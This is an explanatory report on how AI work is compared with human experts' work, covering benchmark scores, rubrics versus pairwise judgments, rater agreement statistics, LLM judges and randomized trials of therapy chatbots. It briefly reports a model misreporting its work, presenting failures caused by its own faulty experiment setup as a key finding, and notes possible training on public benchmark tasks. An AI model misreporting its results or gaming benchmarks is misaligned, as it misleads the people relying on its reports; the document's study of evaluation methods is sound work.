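Newer models score much higher. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, has tested 2026 models on GDPval's public tasks and on an extended set that it kept private.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-back tasks |
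|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 47.6% from 2025. The public GDPval leaderboard reports rates for both wins alone and wins plus ties, as the research group Epoch AI explains, and an automated grader sometimes replaces the experts. It is more useful to compare the two columns with each other. Every model did worse on the held-back tasks, and the model with the lowest public score came first on them. Harder tasks could explain the general drop, but they don't readily explain why Fable 5 lost 13 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 27. Some developers may have trained their models on the public tasks or close imitations of them. That conclusion would benefit Mercor by making private tasks more valuable,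 but the change in ranking is hard to dismiss.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators judged Fable 5's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's on only 15.8% of freelance projects, which included architecture, 3D design, video and data analysis. The best agent managed only 2.5% when the test first came out, so progress has been fast. GDPval is probably easier in part because each request contains all the context the model needs. It also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people, which excludes most of what therapists and diplomats do.

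### Comparisons against rubrics

A *rubric*, such as the CTRS, is a written list of criteria for scoring one piece of work. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against pairwise comparisons in law, where good work is also hard to define and a strong brief can lose because of the facts. Legal experts had already written rubrics for the 30 tasks it used, such as outlining a reply to an opponent's arguments.

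Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the work. The researchers instructed it to write at one of three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions varied six qualities together: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and care with ambiguity. Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the results. On each task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level with the rubric or picked the better output in each of the three possible pairs.

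For each task, the researchers ranked the three levels once from the pooled choices, using the Bradley-Terry model, and once from the average rubric scores. They measured how well each ranking matched the intended order with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, −1 is the reverse order, and random rankings average 0. With three items, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

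The high correlation of 0.908 overstates how reliably individual lawyers judged the outputs. A single choice favoured the higher-level output 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for a pair of rubric scores. Pooling the choices produced a nearly perfect ranking. Each pair of levels received about 17 choices per task, and if 17 lawyers each have a 67% chance of choosing correctly and decide independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. A researcher with only one rater per item should therefore expect accuracy closer to 66.9% than the pooled correlation suggests.

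### How much the three quality levels can settle

Testing two measures of quality requires a standard that comes from neither. Yang and colleagues created one by deliberately making some outputs better than others, which gave them an intended order to test both measures against. But the test depends on that order being right, and there are reasons to doubt that it reflects legal quality alone.

Length is the clearest example. The excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and a rater who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs after the researchers had regenerated the weaker output to make it longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

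Yang and colleagues separate the two influences by assuming that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it. The first win rate is then 50 + Q + L and the second is 50 + Q − L, where L is the contribution of length and Q is everything else. Solving for both gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original preference is associated with length. If both outputs were equally long, the excellent one would win an estimated 57% of the time. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, but the comparison is rough because nobody knows how equal lengths would have affected the rubric scores.

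Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, since covering more exceptions takes more words, and the regenerated outputs may have contained useful extra analysis. Still, the follow-up weakens the idea that side-by-side comparison let the lawyers use expertise that the rubrics missed.

The rubrics' poor result may also be weaker evidence against rubrics than it seems. When the researchers compared outputs on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Suppose a criterion awards a point for noticing that a contract lets a lender withdraw after a merger. A strong model told to write an intermediate answer may notice this anyway. The rubric would then correctly score the answers as equal on a point that experts had considered important in advance, and the lawyers would be choosing between them on other grounds. Yang and colleagues accept that different rubrics might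 have done better.

Two checks indicated that the quality levels differed. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred excellent work to good work in 69 of 100 pairs and good work to intermediate work in 67. But GPT-5.4 made these judgments through pairwise comparison, so they are not neutral evidence on whether comparisons are better than rubrics. The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas human work is often strong in one respect and weak in another.

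The experiment is good evidence that lawyers notice a broad difference more easily by comparing two outputs side by side than by working through these particular rubrics. It is still unclear which method better identifies work that would serve a client in court. Researchers could test the methods more strictly by planting specific faults. For example, they could insert a wrong filing deadline into a long, polished memo and pair it with a plainer memo that has the correct one. In therapy, they could use a warm, fluent session in which the therapist overlooks a hint of self-harm. If a method ranks the faulty work higher, it gives too little weight to an important error.

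Unlike comparisons, rubrics also show what to change. A score of 1 for homework identifies a specific weakness in a therapist's work, which losing 60% of comparisons does not. Some evaluators therefore use both. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines the share of rubric items that a model meets with pairwise ratings of its analysis and presentation. It expresses those ratings in Elo points, the units of chess rankings, which are based on essentially the same formula as Bradley-Terry. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points.

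### Beating a colleague and satisfying an employer

A model can win most of its comparisons and still produce work that nobody would use, if the human work was worse. Epoch AI avoided this problem by testing models against the standard it sets for its own employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do some of the organisation's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would hand over a task to a model that met 100% of them. It would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

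One mistake shows why 65% of the items can be worth much less than 65% of the job. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who received that report would have to redo the experiment, however well GPT-6 Astra had done the rest.

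In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's work in November. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's November result applies only to the tasks left in the evaluation, not to all the work at Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. An employer's standard can also include matters of taste. When Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic and an Epoch designer produced a simple one, the designer had the advantage of working in the house style every day, though the model had many examples of it.

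Researchers can collect both kinds of evidence from the same raters. In the ministry's experiment, each rater could pick the better briefing note and then say whether each note could go to the minister unchanged. If the AI won 60% of the comparisons but only 20% of its notes were fit to send, the ministry would know not to dismiss any desk officers yet. It would also want to know what share of the desk officers' notes were fit to send.

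### Single replies in therapy

Therapy researchers have often compared single written replies to a described problem, a much smaller sample than a day's work. Hatch and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, collected replies from 13 therapists and ChatGPT to short descriptions of couples in therapy. A panel of 830 people rated ChatGPT's replies higher on principles of good therapy, and could rarely tell whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written a reply.

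ChatGPT's replies also tended to be longer, a common difference in such studies. In medicine, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023) used 195 health questions from an online forum. Health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of evaluations. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. The doctors were answering strangers for free, so their answers probably don't represent what they tell patients in a consultation. Given that the lawyers in JudgmentBench changed their minds, some of the preference would probably also disappear if the answers were equally long.

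Comparing single replies creates a further problem in therapy because a therapist's remark is usually meant to get an answer. Suppose a husband says that every conversation with his wife turns into a row about money. A therapist might ask, "What happened the last time?" A chatbot might write a paragraph that acknowledges his frustration, suggests that his wife could be anxious rather than angry, and proposes a weekly time to discuss the bills. A rater who sees only the two replies will probably prefer the paragraph because it offers more to like. But the husband's answer to the therapist's question might have revealed that he lost his savings last month and hasn't told his wife, which would make the advice about bills irrelevant.

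A study of this kind mainly measures how well someone writes a considerate message to a person they can't question. That is a reasonable test for a service that answers written enquiries one at a time. It is also fairer for some diplomatic work than for therapy, because a minister reads a briefing note on its own. A proposal in a negotiation is more like a therapist's question, since its value depends on what the other side does next.

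### How style reveals the source

Removing a name from a document may not hide who wrote it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames in GDPval but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who used these products at work could have recognised which model wrote a document.

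Researchers could edit the AI's text to remove habits that identify it, but then raters would be judging the editor's work too. This is a serious objection in therapy, where wording is a large part of what the therapist does. It is better to give the therapists and the model the same conditions before they write, such as a limit of 80 words and a plain format. This removes the most obvious clues without anyone having to alter the replies. The word limit might handicap one side, but readers of the study can at least see that limit.

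Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking raters, after they finish rating, to guess whether each piece came from an AI or a human. If half the pieces came from an AI and raters guess correctly about half the time, they probably couldn't tell the difference. Only one of the twelve supervisors in Erdem and colleagues' study recognised the AI.

Raters' guesses about whether a person or a machine wrote each reply are less useful for finding out whether the raters were biased. If raters gave higher scores to the replies they believed were human, they may have marked the others down because they suspected a machine, or they may have judged all the replies fairly and then assumed the better ones came from a person. The scores and guesses would look the same in both cases.

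### Labels and cover stories

Researchers can separate the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who readers think wrote it by assigning the labels themselves. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied a message's real source and its stated source independently, so some people read an AI's message labeled as human and others read a human's message labeled as AI. The AI's messages made people feel more heard than the human messages did. But people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI, whoever had written it.

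Telling raters which text came from an AI can reverse the result of a study. In an invented example on a seven-point scale, an AI's wording is rated 0.4 points higher than a therapist's, but an AI label lowers the rating by 0.6 points. Blinded raters would put the AI ahead by 0.4, while raters who saw the true labels would put the therapist ahead by 0.2. Neither group is mistaken, but their ratings are useful for different purposes. Blinded ratings are right for judging how well the AI writes. A developer would also use them to improve the text, with the risk of optimizing for approval. Ratings with true labels are more relevant for predicting how clients will react to a chatbot, because people who use a chatbot usually know what it is.

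Raters who know that a study is about AI may not stay blind even if the work is unlabelled. They may spend their time trying to spot the AI, and by 2026 many people will suspect AI in any anonymous text. A cover story gives them another explanation for the task. Researchers might tell supervisors that they are reviewing therapy transcripts to help plan a training course, and reveal afterwards that some of the therapists were AI systems. Before the reveal, researchers should ask the supervisors what they thought the study was about, to check whether they believed the cover story.

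Telling supervisors that the transcripts come from trainees can itself bias their ratings. They may forgive clumsy questions, or look harder for beginners' mistakes. If the researchers say the same thing about every transcript, human and AI, the bias should affect both groups in much the same way, and the difference between their average ratings will be more trustworthy than either average. A study with no human transcripts can't reduce the bias this way.

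Deceiving raters is easier to justify than deceiving clients. A supervisor who learns that a transcript came from a machine has lost an hour and may be embarrassed, but a client may have told the machine things intended only for a person, and a debriefing can't undo that. The same concern applies to trials that deceive participants during treatment, as a Swedish trial of AI therapy did.

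## How disagreement between raters limits a comparison

Even when blinding stops raters from favouring humans or machines, they can still disagree with one another. Suppose an AI system and a therapist each hold 20 sessions, and supervisors who don't know which is which score them on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The AI averages 41 and the therapist 39. If a different group of supervisors could easily have reversed that order, the two-point lead is very little evidence that the AI did better.

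### The parts of a score

It helps to think of a score as a sum of four parts:

score = quality of the work + severity of the rater + effect of the case + noise

A therapist whose usual work merits a 38 can pass a threshold of 40 in a single session. If the client is unusually talkative and motivated, the session looks better (+4). If the supervisor is strict (−3) but overlooks a clumsy question near the end (+2), the session scores 41.

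Rater strictness, case difficulty and noise each need a different remedy. A strict rater does little harm if the same rater scores both the AI's sessions and the therapist's, because the strictness lowers both. Researchers can even out easy and hard cases by randomly assigning many clients to the AI or the therapist. Noise, such as when a rater is tired or overlooks a line, shrinks when several raters score the same session. But adding raters doesn't correct for an easy client, because they all score a session with that same client.

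### Three statistics for agreement

Researchers report agreement in several ways, and their choice can make the same ratings look perfect or worthless. In this example, two supervisors, A and B, score four sessions, and B always gives ten points less than A.

| Session | Rater A | Rater B | Verdict at a pass mark of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | both fail it |
| 2 | 36 | 26 | both fail it |
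| 3 | 42 | 32 | only A passes it |
| 4 | 48 | 38 | only A passes it |

*Percentage agreement* is how often the raters reach the same verdict, which is 50% here. It can be high by chance. Two raters who each pass 90% of sessions at random will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far the raters do better than luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

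Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Rater B fails every session and rater A fails half of them, so they would agree half the time even if A had picked the failures by tossing a coin. Kappa is therefore 0.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is for scores rather than verdicts. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the sessions, and it has two common versions:

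consistency = V(sessions) / (V(sessions) + V(noise))

absolute agreement = V(sessions) / (V(sessions) + V(raters) + V(noise))

V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the table, the sessions have a variance of 60, the gap between the raters adds 50, and there is no noise. Consistency is 1 because A and B rank and space the sessions identically. Absolute agreement is 60/110, or 0.55, because they give the same session different scores.

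Consistency between raters is enough when every rater scores both the AI's work and the humans' work. Absolute agreement matters when one team scores the AI and another scores the humans, as when Herbener and colleagues compared their chatbot with therapists from earlier studies. Kappa or percentage agreement is more relevant if the score leads to a decision, such as whether to license a system.

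An ICC also depends on how much the sessions differ. With a noise variance of 20, a variance of 60 between sessions gives a consistency ICC of 0.75, but a variance of 5 gives only 0.20, even though the raters are equally careful in both cases. This is a problem when comparing AI with good therapists, because the closer the two are in quality, the less reliably anyone can rank their sessions.

### What more raters can fix

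The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the reliability of one rater's scores, *r*, is 0.45, 45% of the variation in those scores comes from differences between sessions and 55% from the rater. Averaging the scores of three raters doesn't change the 45 but divides the 55 by three, which gives 18.3. Reliability is then 45 / (45 + 18.3), or 0.71. It rises to 0.80 with five raters and 0.89 with ten, so each additional rater adds less.

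Low reliability also makes differences look smaller than they are. If an AI is truly better than therapists by 0.5 standard deviations, a study with one such rater per session will on average find a difference of about 0.34. Five raters would raise this to about 0.45. A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore reflect poor measurement, and researchers should not use it to show that an AI is as good as therapists.

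The formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. When they all make the same mistake, averaging does not remove it. For example, if 15 of the 45 points of shared variation come from a shared preference for long answers, regardless of quality, only 30 points reflect quality.

| Raters | Reliability | Share of variation that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
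| 5 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With enough raters, reliability becomes perfect while a third of the variation in scores still has nothing to do with quality. The lawyers who preferred longer documents may be a real example, and a shared liking for flattering answers would have the same effect. Agreement statistics can't reveal such an error because the raters share it.

### When both raters are right

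Raters can disagree because more than one answer is reasonable, although we have so far counted disagreement as error. For example, if a therapist stays silent for a while after a client starts to cry, a supervisor asked whether this was empathic may find both "yes" and "no" defensible, because silence can give the client space or leave them without support.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why raters give different answers to such questions. They may interpret the question differently, they may lose concentration, or they may consider several answers reasonable and have to pick one. Researchers usually combine the answers into a single "gold" label and mark an LLM judge wrong when it differs. If most supervisors give the silent therapist the benefit of the doubt, the label will be "yes", and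 a judge that answers "no" will lose a point for an answer those supervisors would have accepted.

When raters must pick one answer but find several reasonable, researchers can end up choosing a bad AI judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for several reasonable answers. They recommend asking raters to tick every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it.

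Researchers can also ask raters why they disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. The discussions showed that one rater had misread the proposal in 17% of disagreements and that both had found the text confusing in 6%. Better reading or better writing would help with those. In another 23%, the raters had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which neither more careful reading nor a larger panel would resolve.

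Therapy supervisors also differ in this way, as some of Erdem and colleagues' supervisors did. If a study reports only an average across schools, a reader can't tell whether every rater found the session mediocre or half found it excellent.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that when raters legitimately disagree, researchers should compare a system with one rater at a time and average the results, rather than compare it with the majority vote. The two methods can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose supervisors decide, for each of ten transcripts, whether the therapist should have challenged the client. On six transcripts, 60% of supervisors say yes, and on the other four, all of them do. System A says yes only on the first six, and system B says yes only on the other four. System A matches the majority vote on 60% of the transcripts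 and system B on 40%, but their average agreement with individual supervisors is 36% for A and 64% for B.

| | Agreement with the majority | Average agreement with individual supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 36% |
| Judge B | 40% | 64% |

A ranks higher by majority vote, although it contradicts every supervisor on the four transcripts where they are unanimous. Resnick and colleagues make an exception for questions with a correct answer where every mistake does the same harm. A missed tumour, for example, harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see. Researchers should score against the correct answers if they are available. Without them, no number of raters guarantees the right ranking.

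### How many raters a system is worth

A kappa of 0.46 means little to a clinic manager deciding whether to use an automated rater. Resnick and colleagues offer a more intuitive measure called *rater equivalence*, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgments do as well as the automated rater's.

To calculate a system's rater equivalence, researchers set aside one rater's judgments and measure how well the system predicts them. They then measure how well panels of one, two, three or more of the remaining raters predict the same judgments when each panel's judgments are combined. They repeat both measurements with many different splits of the raters. The scores for panels of increasing size form a *power curve*, and the system's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the system's score. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a system with a rater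 equivalence of 1.96, which matches a panel that has two raters for 96% of the items and one for the rest.

A poor method of combining the human raters' judgments weakens the panel and makes the system look better. Even with a good method, a system with a rater equivalence of five supervisors predicts another supervisor's opinion as well as five colleagues would, including any mistakes they all share, but its judgments are not necessarily five times as useful to a client.

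Rater equivalence prevents a common unfair comparison, in which a model's agreement with a consensus is set against the agreement between individual people. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) had a language model score simulated CBT sessions on a form derived from the CTRS. Sixteen people scored ten of the transcripts. The ICC was 0.77 among the individual people and 0.93 between the model and their consensus. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a consensus of 16 people contains much less noise than one person's scores. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that a single person's scores would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the average of the other 15, so more than half of the model's apparent lead comes from comparing it with a steadier target. The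 study was also not a strong test against experts, because only three of the 16 people were practising physicians and the other 13 came from an online recruitment service.

In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) found that very unreliable expert ratings had hidden both the faults of AI models and the tasks where they could help. The study concerned ratings of classroom teaching, which also has no objective score. On standard measures, encoders, which are models that classify text rather than write it, did better than humans at every rating task. Hardy then used methods that allow for errors in the experts' labels, and found that the models relied on spurious correlations and that both the models and the humans showed racial biases. Hardy estimated that adding ratings from GPT models to the human ones would make the ratings worse, but that on some tasks encoders could reduce bias and cut the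 cost of human rating by 80%.

### Checking an LLM judge

Researchers use LLM judges mostly because expert raters are slow. Reviewing a therapy session often takes a supervisor longer than the session itself. To test a judge, researchers have it rate a sample that humans have also rated, then compare how closely it agrees with the humans and how closely the humans agree with one another.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% among the experts themselves. If there are no ties, a coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the grader's margin over chance is 16 points, about a quarter less than the experts' 21.

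If one deliverable in each pair is truly better and graders make mistakes independently, two experts who agree 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is then right about 75% of the time. Even a perfect grader would agree with an expert only about 82% of the time, so 100% agreement is not a realistic target for an LLM judge.

That calculation fails if the judge shares the humans' mistakes. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right on 90 items out of 100. A perfect system agrees with 90 of the labels. A worse system copies the humans' ten mistakes and makes ten more of its own, so it is right on only 80 items, but it also agrees with 90 of the labels. Agreement with humans can't distinguish the two systems. A model that learned from human writing and human approval could plausibly resemble the worse one.

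In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) checked four LLM judges against three experts with psychiatric training. The judges and experts used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate seven qualities of replies to messages in 1,000 mental health conversations. The replies came from nine language models and a human. The table compares the experts with the LLM judges on three of the seven qualities.

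| Quality | Experts' averages for the nine models | Consistency with the experts | Absolute agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07 to 4.51 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Empathy | 3.62 to 4.60 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Safety | 4.46 to 4.96 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 |

The judges ranked the models much as the experts did on guidance and empathy, but they scored empathy too high. GPT-4o's empathy ratings averaged 0.82 points above the experts'. On safety, the judges could not reliably reproduce even the experts' ranking. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges lacked the necessary expertise. Part of the reason is probably also that the experts scored nearly every model high on safety, which left little difference to detect.

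These ICCs compare each model's average over 1,000 conversations, not its individual replies. A judge could rank nine models correctly and still miss a reply that encourages a client to stop taking medication. The four judges are also old models. A current one might do better, but researchers would need to repeat the check before using it.

### Correcting a judge with a few expert ratings

An LLM judge that is too generous can still be useful if researchers know by how much. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a small set of work that experts have rated with a large set that only the judge has rated:

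corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert − judge) on the small set

If the judge finds that therapists followed 70% of a treatment manual in the large set, and it scores six points higher than experts on the small one, the corrected figure is 64%. The uncertainty in this figure comes from both sets:

(standard error)² = V(judge) / *N* + V(expert − judge) / *n*

*N* is the number of sessions in the large set and *n* is the number in the small one. If there are 30 expert-rated sessions and 288 others, and the standard deviation is 15 points between sessions and 10 points for the expert-judge differences, the standard error is about 2.0 points. The 30 expert ratings alone would give 2.7, so using the judge reduces the error as much as adding about 25 expert-rated sessions would. But if the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error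 is 2.9, and the expert ratings alone would be more precise.

*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used this method on sets of those sizes. The sessions came from human therapists treating people with serious mental illness, and the judge marked each one on 60 yes-or-no items from a version of the CTRS for psychosis. The kappa between two expert supervisors was 0.71. The judge the researchers chose, a small model they could run on their own computers, had a kappa of 0.46 with the supervisors, but its average still needed a correction of only one percentage point. One larger model needed corrections of 24 to 28 points when it scored items before looking for evidence.

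The correction is small despite the mediocre kappa because the judge's errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The judge is therefore useful for estimating how well a whole clinic follows the manual, but it doesn't help a supervisor find out which therapist needs training. The one-point figure probably also makes the judge look a little better than it is, because Pillai and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model, reasoning method and way of dividing up the items, and chose the best using the same 30 sessions. A new set of expert ratings would give a fairer estimate.

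They also tested the judge without using experts' scores. In a separate trial, one therapist gave some clients CBT and others only supportive contact. The judge scored the CBT sessions higher on all five CBT skills, although the difference for guided discovery could have been due to chance. In the original study, its scores for social skills training rose from 1.3 to about 3.2 in weeks seven and eight, when the manual prescribes that training. These results show that the judge can detect which techniques a therapist uses, but they are weaker evidence that it can distinguish good technique from bad.

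The judge's errors may also differ between human and AI work. If an LLM judge overrates therapists by one point and chatbots by five, a correction based only on therapists' sessions would leave the chatbots four points too high. Researchers would need expert ratings of both. Guerdan and colleagues make the more basic objection that the method treats each human rating as correct. If raters have to choose one answer for an ambiguous session, their ratings will distort the corrected average too.

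Agreement between LLM judges is no substitute for agreement between human experts. Pillai and colleagues generated feedback for therapists by two methods and asked three experts which version in each of 30 pairs was clearer and which was easier to act on. The experts' average kappa was −0.02 for clarity and 0.15 for ease of action. Two LLM judges, comparing the full set of pairs, agreed with each other much better, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.48. When the experts scored each piece of feedback on its own, both methods averaged well above 4 out of 5, so the two versions may have been about equally good. The LLM judges may have agreed only because they shared a preference about something minor.

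### TASTE

Judging a research proposal is like judging a treatment plan because an expert must decide whether it is promising before anyone can know the result. TASTE tests whether models can do this for AI safety research, again by measuring their agreement with human experts.

At first, the ten researchers who supplied the judgments barely agreed. When one preferred a proposal to another, researchers from outside their discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all the judgments and 68% for those marked as "strong confidence". Discussion seems to have helped mainly where the researchers were sure of themselves, though that result comes from only 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart out of five. They estimate that human experts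 agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the other 18 results are compatible with guessing. If all 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score significantly above 50% by luck would be nearly 40%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

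Baig and colleagues found two weaknesses in the models' judgments. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared one, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers.

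A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. If so, the 77% may reflect first impressions more than considered expert judgment. A funder who spends a day on each proposal might disagree with both the researchers and the models.

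## Randomized trials of AI therapy

Randomized trials test whether AI therapy helps clients, which supervisors can fail to determine even when they agree closely about a session. Researchers randomly assign some participants to an AI therapist and the rest to something else, then compare the two groups' symptoms some weeks later. Participants usually report their own symptoms on a questionnaire, which is an imperfect measure of recovery but a more direct one than a supervisor's score for guided discovery.

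### What random assignment does

People tend to seek therapy when they feel worse than usual, so many would feel better a month later whatever they did. Anyone who compares their scores before and after treatment will credit the treatment with this recovery. A comparison group recovers in the same way, so subtracting its improvement from the treated group's leaves the improvement that the treatment caused.

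Subtracting one group's result from the other's isolates the effect of treatment only if the groups are otherwise alike. Suppose a fifth of the participants will find work during the trial, which lifts their mood. If participants chose their own treatment, the more energetic ones might pick the chatbot and also get most of the jobs. If researchers assign treatments at random, each group of 100 will have about 20 people who find work, and the two counts will typically differ by about six through chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the typical gap falls from six percentage points to two. Random assignment also tends to balance causes that nobody thought to record.

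Because the groups differ at the start only by chance, statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance could produce. They usually report a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true difference in 95% of trials.

Random assignment can't prevent bias from data that go missing later in a trial. In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, researchers in Hong Kong randomly assigned 124 people evenly to the two services. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, but only 41 in the hotline group did. The missing scores from a third of the hotline group could have shifted the comparison in either direction.

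### What each comparison group can show

A waiting list is the easiest comparison to arrange. Participants on the list get the treatment when the trial is over. If the treated group does better, getting the treatment now is better than waiting for it, but the trial can't show why. The chatbot's technique may have helped, or the habit of writing about one's worries every day, or the pleasure of getting a place. The trial may also exaggerate the benefit. People on the list may put off looking for other help because they know treatment is coming, and those who got the chatbot may describe their symptoms a little too favourably because they know which group they are in.

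Researchers can test one feature of a treatment by comparing it with a program that lacks that feature. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial of two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot based on CBT. One version had generative AI elements and the other was rule-based. The trial was double-blind, which would be impossible with a waiting list as the control. A difference between the groups would be evidence about the effect of generative AI, but it would not show that either version works better than no treatment.

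To test whether an AI does as well as a human practitioner, researchers need a comparison group treated by the kind of practitioner the claim is about. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, assigned 90 young adults to a chatbot, human peer counsellors or no treatment. The researchers told the counsellors' clients that they were talking to an AI, so that both treatment groups would have the same belief about the source. But peer counsellors are not licensed therapists, and clients who think they are talking to a machine may lose any benefit of knowing that a person is listening.

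### Effect size

Many of these trials measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. Suppose the chatbot group averages 9 after treatment, the comparison group averages 12, and the standard deviation is 6. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation:

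d = (9 − 12) / 6 = −0.5

The minus sign means fewer symptoms in the chatbot group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group has fewer symptoms than 69% of the comparison group. Some researchers report g, which is nearly the same number but corrects for small samples.

Effect sizes let researchers combine trials that used different questionnaires, but they also depend on who took part. A three-point improvement on the PHQ-9 is an effect size of 0.5 when the standard deviation is 6 and 0.75 when it is 4, so a trial that admits only people with similar symptoms can report a larger effect from the same improvement. It therefore helps to look at the improvement in points as well.

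### Therabot

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes it as the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). They gave 106 of the participants access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

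The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports that depression scores (PHQ-9) fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks, a difference of 3.50. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22, a difference of 3.71. The effect on anxiety was 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and the effect on worries about weight was 0.82 and 0.63. Only seven people dropped out, and the average user sent 260 messages.

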